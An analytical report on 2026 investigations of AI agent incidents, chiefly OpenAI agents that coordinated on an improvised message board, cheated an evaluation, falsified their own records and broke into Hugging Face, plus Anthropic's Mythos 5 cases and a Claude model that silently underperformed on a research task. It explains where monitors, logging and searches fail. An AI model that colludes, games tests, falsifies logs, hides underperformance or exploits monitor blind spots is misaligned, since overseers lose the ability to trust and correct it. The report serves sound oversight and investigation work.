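But haste contributed to both of Anthropic's main errors. A quick search missed a set of transcripts, and a quick reading of the models' reasoning led to a diagnosis that was too favourable to them. For a month, that diagnosis was the company's only public explanation. AISI published just as quickly about the same model, Mythos 5, but wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI had not built the model, so it had less reason to defend it. A developer could follow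 AISI's example by publishing the facts at once and explaining the model's behaviour only after it has run the experiments.

The missing transcripts are harder to guard against. An outside reader of the July report could have questioned the diagnosis, because Anthropic had quoted some of the evidence against it, but nobody outside could have known that the search was incomplete, since only Anthropic knew which records it held. Anthropic might not have found the gap either if it had not been preparing for METR's review.

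These accounts also come from organisations that chose to publish. In July Anthropic urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. If a developer did so and found an incident but did not disclose it, there would be no public record unless the victim noticed.

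## What outside investigators found in 2026

OpenAI invited outside investigators while its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices in late July and August 2026. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

### What happened

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that could not get a file left a note on Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages, asking whether other agents had the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By the end of the month they were using the server as a message board and as a way onto the internet. In late June they gained administrator control of it, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. The message board disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the server.

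On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, including ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to capture a flag. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and intended each to work alone.

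On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked for help on the rebuilt server, and within hours dozens of others were exchanging messages there. Two days later, one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By 12 July, agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

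Agents also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters, and this activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own part in the break-in.

### What the outsiders agreed to investigate

METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, the day after METR published its proposal for such investigations. The agreement covered seven questions, six of which resembled questions in the proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether copies of a model worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. A finding that it did could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

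The agreement left out three other subjects from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The outside investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done, but had no mandate to judge how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

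OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator control of Artifactory, to 13 July, when they made their last significant attack on Hugging Face. This excluded the message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Even within this period, nearly all the evidence was from 7 July or later. METR saw only one earlier transcript and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, during that time agents kept control of the server for more than a week and shared credentials through the board, and staff let the suspicious evaluation run continue. OpenAI may regard these events as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but the outside investigators could not check whether they were.

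### How three people worked

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI supplied it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers over six days on site. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents.

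The transcripts did not record when each action happened, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times within the limits of the visit. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the current time, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also matched messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, which showed who had given work to whom.

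The investigators ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to warn them. They ran out of time to use much of the analysis from three of these searches, including the one on evading security checks.

The outside investigators could not query the research model, which ran about 95% of the agents involved. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Containing a dangerous model this way is sensible, but it ruled out replays like Anthropic's.

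### How the return visits changed the evidence

The original plan was for one visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and part of the message board; on request, about 200 more transcripts and the whole board, which arrived late on the last day | A draft that drew no confident conclusions |
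| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with an explanation of how OpenAI had selected them | Approximate timings, a first map of the board, and signs that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which the investigators already had | A nearly complete record, the history of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that some agents had falsified records |

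The investigators discovered the gap by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but only three of those came from an agent whose transcript the investigators had. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for nearly all the rest.

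The new transcripts from the third visit also helped the investigators correct a mistake. They had taken PHASEONE, a name that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the group's work. If the investigators had published after the first or second visit, they would have included this mistake and missed the successful falsification of records.

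OpenAI did not supply the larger set of records when the investigators first asked. On 3 August they proposed a broader collection, but said they could proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because collecting the records would take substantial time. In their next draft, on 7 August, the investigators warned that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later OpenAI confirmed this and invited them back to see a fuller set. Being free to disclose the gap probably helped the investigators close it. But they had no right to the records, whereas an NTSB investigator could have ordered the company to hand them over. If OpenAI had kept to its first answer, they would have had to publish without most of the evidence.

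### What the outsiders added

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

METR also showed how the agents organised themselves. The board's founder passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents persuaded others that had little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' tasks but could teach the group something. The investigators believe that the group reached milestones no agent could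 have reached alone. But the agents sometimes quarrelled or duplicated work, and they did not achieve their main aim in the period METR studied.

Early accounts described a different aim. In July, OpenAI said the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have regarded this as cheating. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flags in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they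 could have got full marks by submitting what they already had.

This makes the behaviour look worse, because the agents had already cheated and broke into another company while looking for a way to hide it. It also affects the remedy, since keeping the answers off the internet would not have stopped them.

The agents often wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but joined anyway because their own task was impossible, other agents were taking part, or the group might benefit. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part or objected to a tactic. METR found similar cases, but reports that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Readers who saw only OpenAI's quotations could easily have thought refusal was more common.

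METR's explanation of the motive depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. That reasoning is more convincing here because the agents' actions fit it. They continued for days after they had the answers, and spent much of that time working on ways to tamper with the test or its records. It would have been better still to tell the model that nobody would check how it got the flag and see whether it still attacked, but that experiment would have required access to the model.

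### How OpenAI's own account compares

OpenAI could describe much that the outsiders had agreed not to examine, including the events of May and June, the missed warnings and the attack on its own systems. It also had help from CrowdStrike, which worked for OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI says its external advisers, including CrowdStrike, validated key findings and suggested changes to its technology and procedures. It does not say which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether the firm disagreed with any. CrowdStrike's involvement gives some reassurance about the facts of the break-in, but readers have no separate opinion from the firm.

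OpenAI's most useful addition concerns training. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It searched the records of a training run that contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which would have made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they had longer to reason. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

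The two accounts agree less about the agents' motive. In its technical report, OpenAI still describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In a blog post published the same day, it says that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. The blog post agrees with METR. OpenAI evidently had the evidence for this explanation but did not give the same explanation in both documents.

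A more important discrepancy concerns tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those OpenAI had supplied, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All were small tests and easy to spot, though subtler ones would have been harder to detect. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI meant only that agents had failed to alter earlier entries. METR never saw agents alter earlier entries either. OpenAI should clarify what it meant, because monitoring depends on agents being unable to rewrite what the monitor reads.

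OpenAI's own training records make it harder to accept its description of the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR mentions this in a footnote because the wider pattern was outside the scope of its investigation.

Agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because OpenAI read several drafts of METR's report and used the outside investigators' work in its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check OpenAI's claims.

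### What remains unanswered

METR summarises the agents' prompt, which told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, but the exact wording is still unavailable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, even though companies can customise the standard ExploitGym prompts.

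METR also could not discover why the attack lost momentum. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators had stopped. METR suspects that some outside process unexpectedly shut down many of the agents. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it may have been lucky that they stopped, and nobody knows how much further they would have gone.

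Nobody outside OpenAI has scrutinized the staff's decisions either. One team noticed in late May that the models were colluding, contrary to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report on 10 August that staff had not noticed for weeks. It is still unclear why the team's discovery did not lead anyone with enough authority to stop the runs. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded.

Only OpenAI has described the attack on its own research cluster, though an outside investigator would have had good reason to examine one episode closely. Agents based on a different internal model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. That model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra. If one model's agents can use access left by another's, shutting down the earlier model does not end the incident.

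OpenAI's claims about its safeguards have not been checked either. It says that if its current monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied the incident and then made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.

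Evidence of a wider pattern has since appeared. In September, Fortune (2026) reported another case, in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face break-in, he and Representative Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

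### Whether this was an independent investigation

OpenAI calls METR and Redwood's work an independent investigation. Some critics say it was not independent, because OpenAI set the scope, supplied the evidence, could redact the report and will decide whether to invite the same people again. They argue that OpenAI got credit for an outside inquiry while keeping the most embarrassing subjects out of it. Some also argue that the investigators should have insisted on seeing how the agents first began to cooperate, and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

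Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, does not think OpenAI's need to protect its trade secrets justifies the limits, although this is a common defence of them. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The NTSB has power over manufacturers' trade secrets, which supports her argument.

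The investigators concede part of the criticism in a footnote. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced their judgement while they drafted and edited the report, though they stand by its conclusions. Their main safeguard was to disclose the conflict, and the research on auditors suggests that disclosure is a weak safeguard.

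They defend the exercise by arguing that it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers while the company is still working out what happened. They add that OpenAI's staff answered questions openly during a busy period, provided more data on request and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

I find this a convincing reason to have taken part. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for its logs and did not get them. If METR and Redwood had refused the terms, the public would probably have had no outside analysis of the transcripts. The investigators also published facts unwelcome to OpenAI, such as the falsified records, and were candid about errors in their own analysis.

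Early access does not make an investigation independent. The investigators' findings about the agents deserve considerable trust, especially those from the third visit, when they could test how complete the evidence was. But they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's management, safeguards or repairs, so their report provides no assurance about those. Calling the whole exercise an independent investigation of the incident makes this limit easy to miss.

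### METR and the Anthropic incidents

METR had published no findings on Anthropic's four incidents by 5 December 2026, about three months after Anthropic disclosed that it had signed an agreement for METR to examine them. In the meantime, METR published two other assessments of Anthropic that readers could mistake for the incident investigation.

The first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), assesses part of the company's general case about the risks from its models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much better access for this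 one, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's explanation of its four incidents therefore still rests mainly on its own experiments. The closest outside comparison is the AI Security Institute's October study of Mythos 5, which dealt with a different incident. METR could help most by checking what the company's publications don't show, such as whether Anthropic's second search covered every relevant record.

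## Whether the developer's own tools can be trusted to find its failures

An outside investigator who checks a developer's search for failures starts from records made by the developer's software, and usually needs the developer's AI models to read them. If the software didn't log an event, or a model misreads the record, the fault can mislead an independent investigator as easily as an employee. The 2026 disclosures include faults at every step from logging events to drawing conclusions.

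### Events that leave no record

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that traffic from some of its contractors had wrongly carried a setting meant only for internal use from May 2025 to April 2026. These contractors work for outside vendors, talking to Anthropic's models and giving feedback on them. The setting switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of conversations those classifiers would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000.

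For eleven months, an auditor checking that log would have found no alarms from contractors and could easily have concluded that they were behaving well. A simple precaution is to send a harmless test message that should trigger the classifier and check that the alarm appears in the log.

Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything people had typed during the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about the transcripts Sonnet 5 marked, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones the model missed. Anthropic said finding this fault made it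 more likely that similar ones existed elsewhere.

In another case, Anthropic had no transcript to review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's commentary, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the problem through the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

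By 31 August Anthropic had extended its monitoring of stored transcripts to most other internal uses of agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An investigator would still want a list of the uses that the monitoring does not cover.

OpenAI's records had smaller gaps. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment, and when the container reset, the transcript could lose the latest activity. METR estimates that resets removed 3% to 4% of what agents did after they found the message board. One agent found messages it did not remember sending, because a reset had erased its memory too. Losses this small probably did not change METR's main findings, though the transcripts could be missing a brief but important action. Agents can also falsify records of their own actions, as some did at OpenAI, so even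 a complete transcript may be inaccurate.

### Choosing which records to search

OpenAI assembled METR's first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the known steps of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, its internal systems and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. A search like this finds more of what investigators already know about, and this one did even that poorly, since most of the attack was missing from the set.

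For METR's last visit, OpenAI used a broader and simpler rule. It supplied all 1,196 transcripts from the relevant evaluation, dated 7 to 13 July, that contained the address of the agents' main message board. Anyone can see that this rule excludes agents that never used the main board. METR found that agents had also exchanged information through other parts of the same server and through outside services, though it believes these carried only a small minority of their communication.

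METR tested its coverage by tracing random messages back to the agents that wrote them. This worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so each could reveal gaps in the other. In the final set, only one of 100 messages had no identifiable author. With that sample size, the true share could be almost 5%, which is roughly consistent with METR's estimate that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But the sample came from the board, so it could not reveal agents that had worked without it.

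The tracing also had errors, which made METR's first set look even less complete than it was. METR's AI model traced three messages about the attack to their authors, but OpenAI traced six when it searched the set more carefully. The model had therefore missed at least half of those it could have traced.

Anthropic's first search left similar doubts about coverage. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation its 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. The questions were justified, because the search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Someone might have found that gap without reading any transcripts, by comparing the runs Anthropic searched with separate evidence of which runs took place, such as billing records or computer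 logs.

### What a search of 481 million transcripts can show

Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found seven bad runs, all from the four known incidents. An investigator who distrusted the search and read 10,000 of those transcripts at random would have about a one in 7,000 chance of finding even one of the seven (10,000 × 7 ÷ 481,000,000). At ten minutes per transcript, the reading would take one person about 42 working weeks.

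The investigator would have to read about 45 million transcripts to have an even chance of finding one of the seven. Sampling from the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first pass had selected would help only a little, since a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.8% chance of including one.

A good way to test a developer's search tool is to have someone who did not design it hide transcripts of bad behaviour among the real ones and count how many it finds. A tool that misses 5% of such cases has about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of finding 60 out of 60, so a tool that finds all 60 probably misses fewer than 5%. If it finds 59, its miss rate could plausibly be almost 8%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to find about 300 out of 300.

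The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic could not learn much from finding its known incidents again. A search that missed a third of such runs would still find all seven incidents about 6% of the time. The seven were also not independent tests, because in four of them the same model attacked the same company. The people who designed the second search also already knew what the incidents looked like.

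A planting test shows only how well a search finds cases like the ones planted. METR had a similar problem when it estimated the times of agents' actions. To check its method, it hid known times one by one and tried to reconstruct them. Across about 139,000 attempts, the median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. But the known times tended to cluster, so most of the hidden ones were close to another known time, which made them easier to estimate. Planted cases that are too obvious would likewise make a search look better than it is.

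A good set of planted failures would include kinds that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic's first pass kept only transcripts with signs of internet access. If an agent had quietly spoiled a colleague's experiment without going online, the first pass might have discarded the transcript. Planting a few cases like that would show how often the first pass discards them.

### AI models as investigators

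METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of its reading, although Sol had also run some of the agents in the attack. METR had little alternative because the task was so large. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to the model in six days, and OpenAI raised its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards interfered with the analysis at first, so OpenAI gave METR access without them. Other investigators who use a commercial model to study hacking may also need its developer to give them access without such safeguards.

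Sol made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. When METR searched for agents that had considered warning a human, Sol returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. People can easily check ten results, but doing so does not show them which cases the model missed.

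METR was also concerned that Sol was too charitable. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and had described the code as temporary diagnostics. Sol's summary did not make clear that this description was deceptive. When METR asked another agent running on Sol for a second review, that agent suggested the first summary might have been too harsh, because the agents on the message board had approved the submission.

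METR saw no specific sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out. A model can also do less than its users asked without telling them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an experiment where Anthropic asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that make a model misaligned. Claude improved on existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and staff found out only three days later. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with the refusal, since the task could have done harm, but objects that Claude did not disclose it. If a model did the same during an incident search, investigators could wrongly conclude that there were no incidents to find.

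Anthropic's experience with its Risk Report is more encouraging. The company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected that Anthropic had removed an especially informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms. A developer's model can evidently criticise the developer when asked, but nobody knows how many faults it missed in its 24-minute review.

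Controlled experiments give more reason for caution. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models score summaries written by themselves, other models and people. The models tended to score their own summaries higher, even when human judges rated the quality as equal. This bias was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges also favoured other models that made similar mistakes. Neither paper tested models on incident transcripts, but both findings fit METR's experience with Sol.

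Investigators can reduce the effect of such a bias by comparing the same model grader's scores before and after a change, such as adding evidence that a target is real. Anthropic has the most confidence in results of this kind. If the grader is equally lenient both times, the difference between the scores may still be accurate. Figures that depend on a single grader's judgement, such as the percentage of runs in which a model behaved recklessly, deserve more doubt.

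### Monitors and the model's written reasoning

Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The monitor consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, which read stored records, and a second stage that filtered its alerts. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning but left the instructions, actions and results. Mythos 5's repeated claim to be in a simulation had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

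Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor would not always help. In the run where the internal research model broke into a real company's system, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to recognise from the transcript alone. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have staff review the cases where the results differ. This would roughly double the cost of monitoring, but it would have drawn attention to Mythos 5.

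A monitor's instructions can also create a blind spot. Anthropic tested a different classifier, which blocks dangerous actions in its programming tool Claude Code. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Its instructions allowed legitimate capture-the-flag exercises, and the research model's run looked unusually like one.

Written reasoning may become less informative if training puts pressure on it. During reinforcement learning, the scoring system is supposed to evaluate a model's actions without access to its private reasoning, because otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic discovered that some of its scoring had accidentally included the reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes its estimates that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos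 5. Anthropic had previously believed it had fixed nearly all such leaks, but it later found more.

The effect of these leaks is uncertain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and some of the models learned to hide their bad behaviour. Anthropic's leaks were accidental and affected a small share of training, so they may have had a much smaller effect. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the leaks substantially reduced how well monitors could read Mythos Preview's reasoning.

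A monitor also has to read the records where failures occur. According to ai.rud.is, as of the August report, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic covered all the reasoning from the most common agent software and a quarter of the significant actions by common coding agents. The monitors read 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools, and 0.02% of everything else. The cybersecurity incidents had occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

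Low coverage and a low flag rate compound each other. Mythos 5's run contained 1,881 actions. If the monitor had sampled each action independently at 0.2%, it would have read about four. If it flagged only 1% of the actions it read, the chance of even one alert would have been about 4%. At the 50% flag rate Anthropic measured without the reasoning, that chance would have been about 85%. The real system may sample differently, but the example suggests that improving the monitor could matter as much as having it read more.

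### Why a second search can miss the same cases

A second search can catch bad runs that the first one missed, but it helps less the more their errors overlap. If each search misses 20% of bad runs, both miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they fail on the same runs. In that case, the second search finds nothing new and creates false confidence in the results.

Related models are likely to fail on the same runs because they learned from much of the same data, and the same company trained them on what counts as acceptable. A model that has learned to assume unfamiliar websites are fake may make the same assumption when it reads another model's transcript. Investigators make shared failures more likely when they give both models the same instructions or the same incomplete records.

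Overlap can also mislead investigators who use it to estimate how many bad runs they have missed. Suppose two searches each find 40 bad runs, of which 38 are the same. A standard estimate of the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the number in common, which gives about 42. The searches have found 42 different runs between them, so by this estimate they have found almost all of them. But the estimate assumes that the searches make independent errors. If a hundred other bad runs contain an excuse that causes both models to miss them, the estimate will still be about 42 when the true total is at least 142.

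Using a model from another developer to look for failures should help, but perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were also highly correlated across developers. An investigator should therefore test a pair of models on planted failures and count how many both miss, rather than assume that models from different developers make different mistakes.

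### Replaying the incident

METR had no replays to set against Sol's interpretation of the agents' motives, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use.

Another model is a poor substitute for the one involved in an incident. Anthropic used several of its models to replay the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in only about 23% of replays, while Opus 5 declined every time. An investigator who had only Opus 5 might have concluded that the incident was almost impossible. Anthropic cautions that a substitute's replay starts from Mythos 5's earlier actions and lasts only one turn, so it may not predict what the substitute would do in a whole run of its own.

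A simulated reconstruction can also make a failure hard to interpret. When Anthropic rebuilt the hacking exercise in simulation, every model that took severely harmful actions treated some part of the scenario as fake. Because the scenario was fake, researchers could not tell whether the model had reasoned badly or had correctly recognised the test.

The best solution is to preserve the original model and let investigators use it under supervision on isolated computers. OpenAI encrypted its research model, which protected it from misuse but did not necessarily rule out such access later. A developer should also keep the software and settings used with the model, since a replay with different tools or a different prompt may produce different behaviour.

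### Which records to keep

Public databases of AI incidents usually lack the evidence needed to find a cause because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, the databases rely mainly on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. Their proposal borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It divides causes into system factors, which come from how the developer built the agent; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools available; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or makes a bad decision. Investigators would test possible causes using activity logs, system documentation, access to the system itself, and information about the agent's tools.

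Applied to the Mythos 5 incident, the scheme would call for quite different records for each cause.

| Type of cause | Possible cause in this case | Records that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Anthropic left out training tasks that taught respect for limits | Descriptions of the training data; saved versions of the model; reasons for choosing between them |
| Contextual | The prompt wrongly said there was no internet access | The exact prompt; network settings at the time; messages between Anthropic and Irregular |
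| Cognitive | The model explained away evidence that its target was real | The full transcript, including reasoning and the result of every action |

An ordinary activity log would cover only the last row well. The causes in the other rows involve decisions people made before the run began, so a developer with perfect transcripts could still be unable to explain an incident. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI update, withdrawn in 2025, that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Several training changes had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI suspected that together they had caused the problem. Without a record of each change, investigators would have had little chance of testing that explanation.

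Developers should also keep records of their monitoring. An investigator needs to know which monitor was running, what instructions it had, and which transcripts it read or skipped. Without this information, the investigator can't tell whether the monitor classified an unflagged run as harmless or skipped it.

How long records should be kept depends on how long failures go unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it has caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Thirty days would be far too short for evaluation records, since Anthropic's earliest known incident was discovered about seven months after it happened. A year would be a more sensible minimum. Most evaluation records contain no customer conversations, so keeping them longer raises fewer privacy concerns,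 although they may contain attack methods that need protection.

### Checks from outside the developer's tools

An investigator could have another developer's model reread part of the evidence, but few companies would send confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model would avoid this problem, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. These models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones and may misread long or technical transcripts. They would be most useful for a second opinion on selected cases, including some that the developer's model had cleared.

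Planted cases can test any of these models, but somebody independent of the search team has to write them and keep them secret. If the cases leak into training data, future models may learn to recognise them, and the test will make a search look better than it is. The writers also need to replace old cases as real incidents reveal new ways to fail. This is a modest amount of work compared with searching millions of transcripts, and it would give outsiders a miss rate they could compare between developers.

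Having a third party hold logs would address a different problem, the possibility that someone alters or deletes them. The cheapest version uses cryptographic fingerprints, short codes calculated from the contents of a file. A developer would send the third party a fingerprint of each day's logs. If anyone later changed a log, its fingerprint would no longer match. The third party would never see a transcript, so little could leak. But fingerprints cannot restore a deleted file. Full copies would protect against deletion but would give thieves another target. Neither method would have helped with the contractor traffic, because the software had stopped recording flags.

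People read too slowly to search for rare failures, but they can check a model's reading of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes. People should therefore review the cases where their judgment is likely to change the result, such as transcripts that two monitors classify differently or that a search only just rejected. Anthropic's monitoring system already passes about 50 cases a week to researchers after filtering out likely false alarms. Including some of the rejected cases would help researchers find out what the filter misses. They should also read a few transcripts with no particular question in mind, because an automated search looks mainly for what its designers thought to describe. Anthropic's staff discovered Claude's silent refusal by reading its notebook.

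## Who controls scope, payment and publication

An outside investigator works at an AI developer under an agreement that sets which questions the investigator may ask, who pays, what evidence the developer supplies and how much of that evidence the public will see. A developer that gets the terms it wants has little need to interfere later, because the agreement already excludes the most awkward subjects.

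The table compares four agreements from 2026. Two covered incidents (the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four cases). The other two covered general assessments, but they show how similar terms work in practice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these in unusual detail. The payment and interview details for METR's study of Anthropic's research come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

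| Engagement | Scope | Payment | Access | Developer's control over publication | Disclosure of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in (August) | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | No fee; about $400,000 of free model use | Records that OpenAI supplied and talks with staff, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | A summary statement, plus notes in wording both sides accepted |
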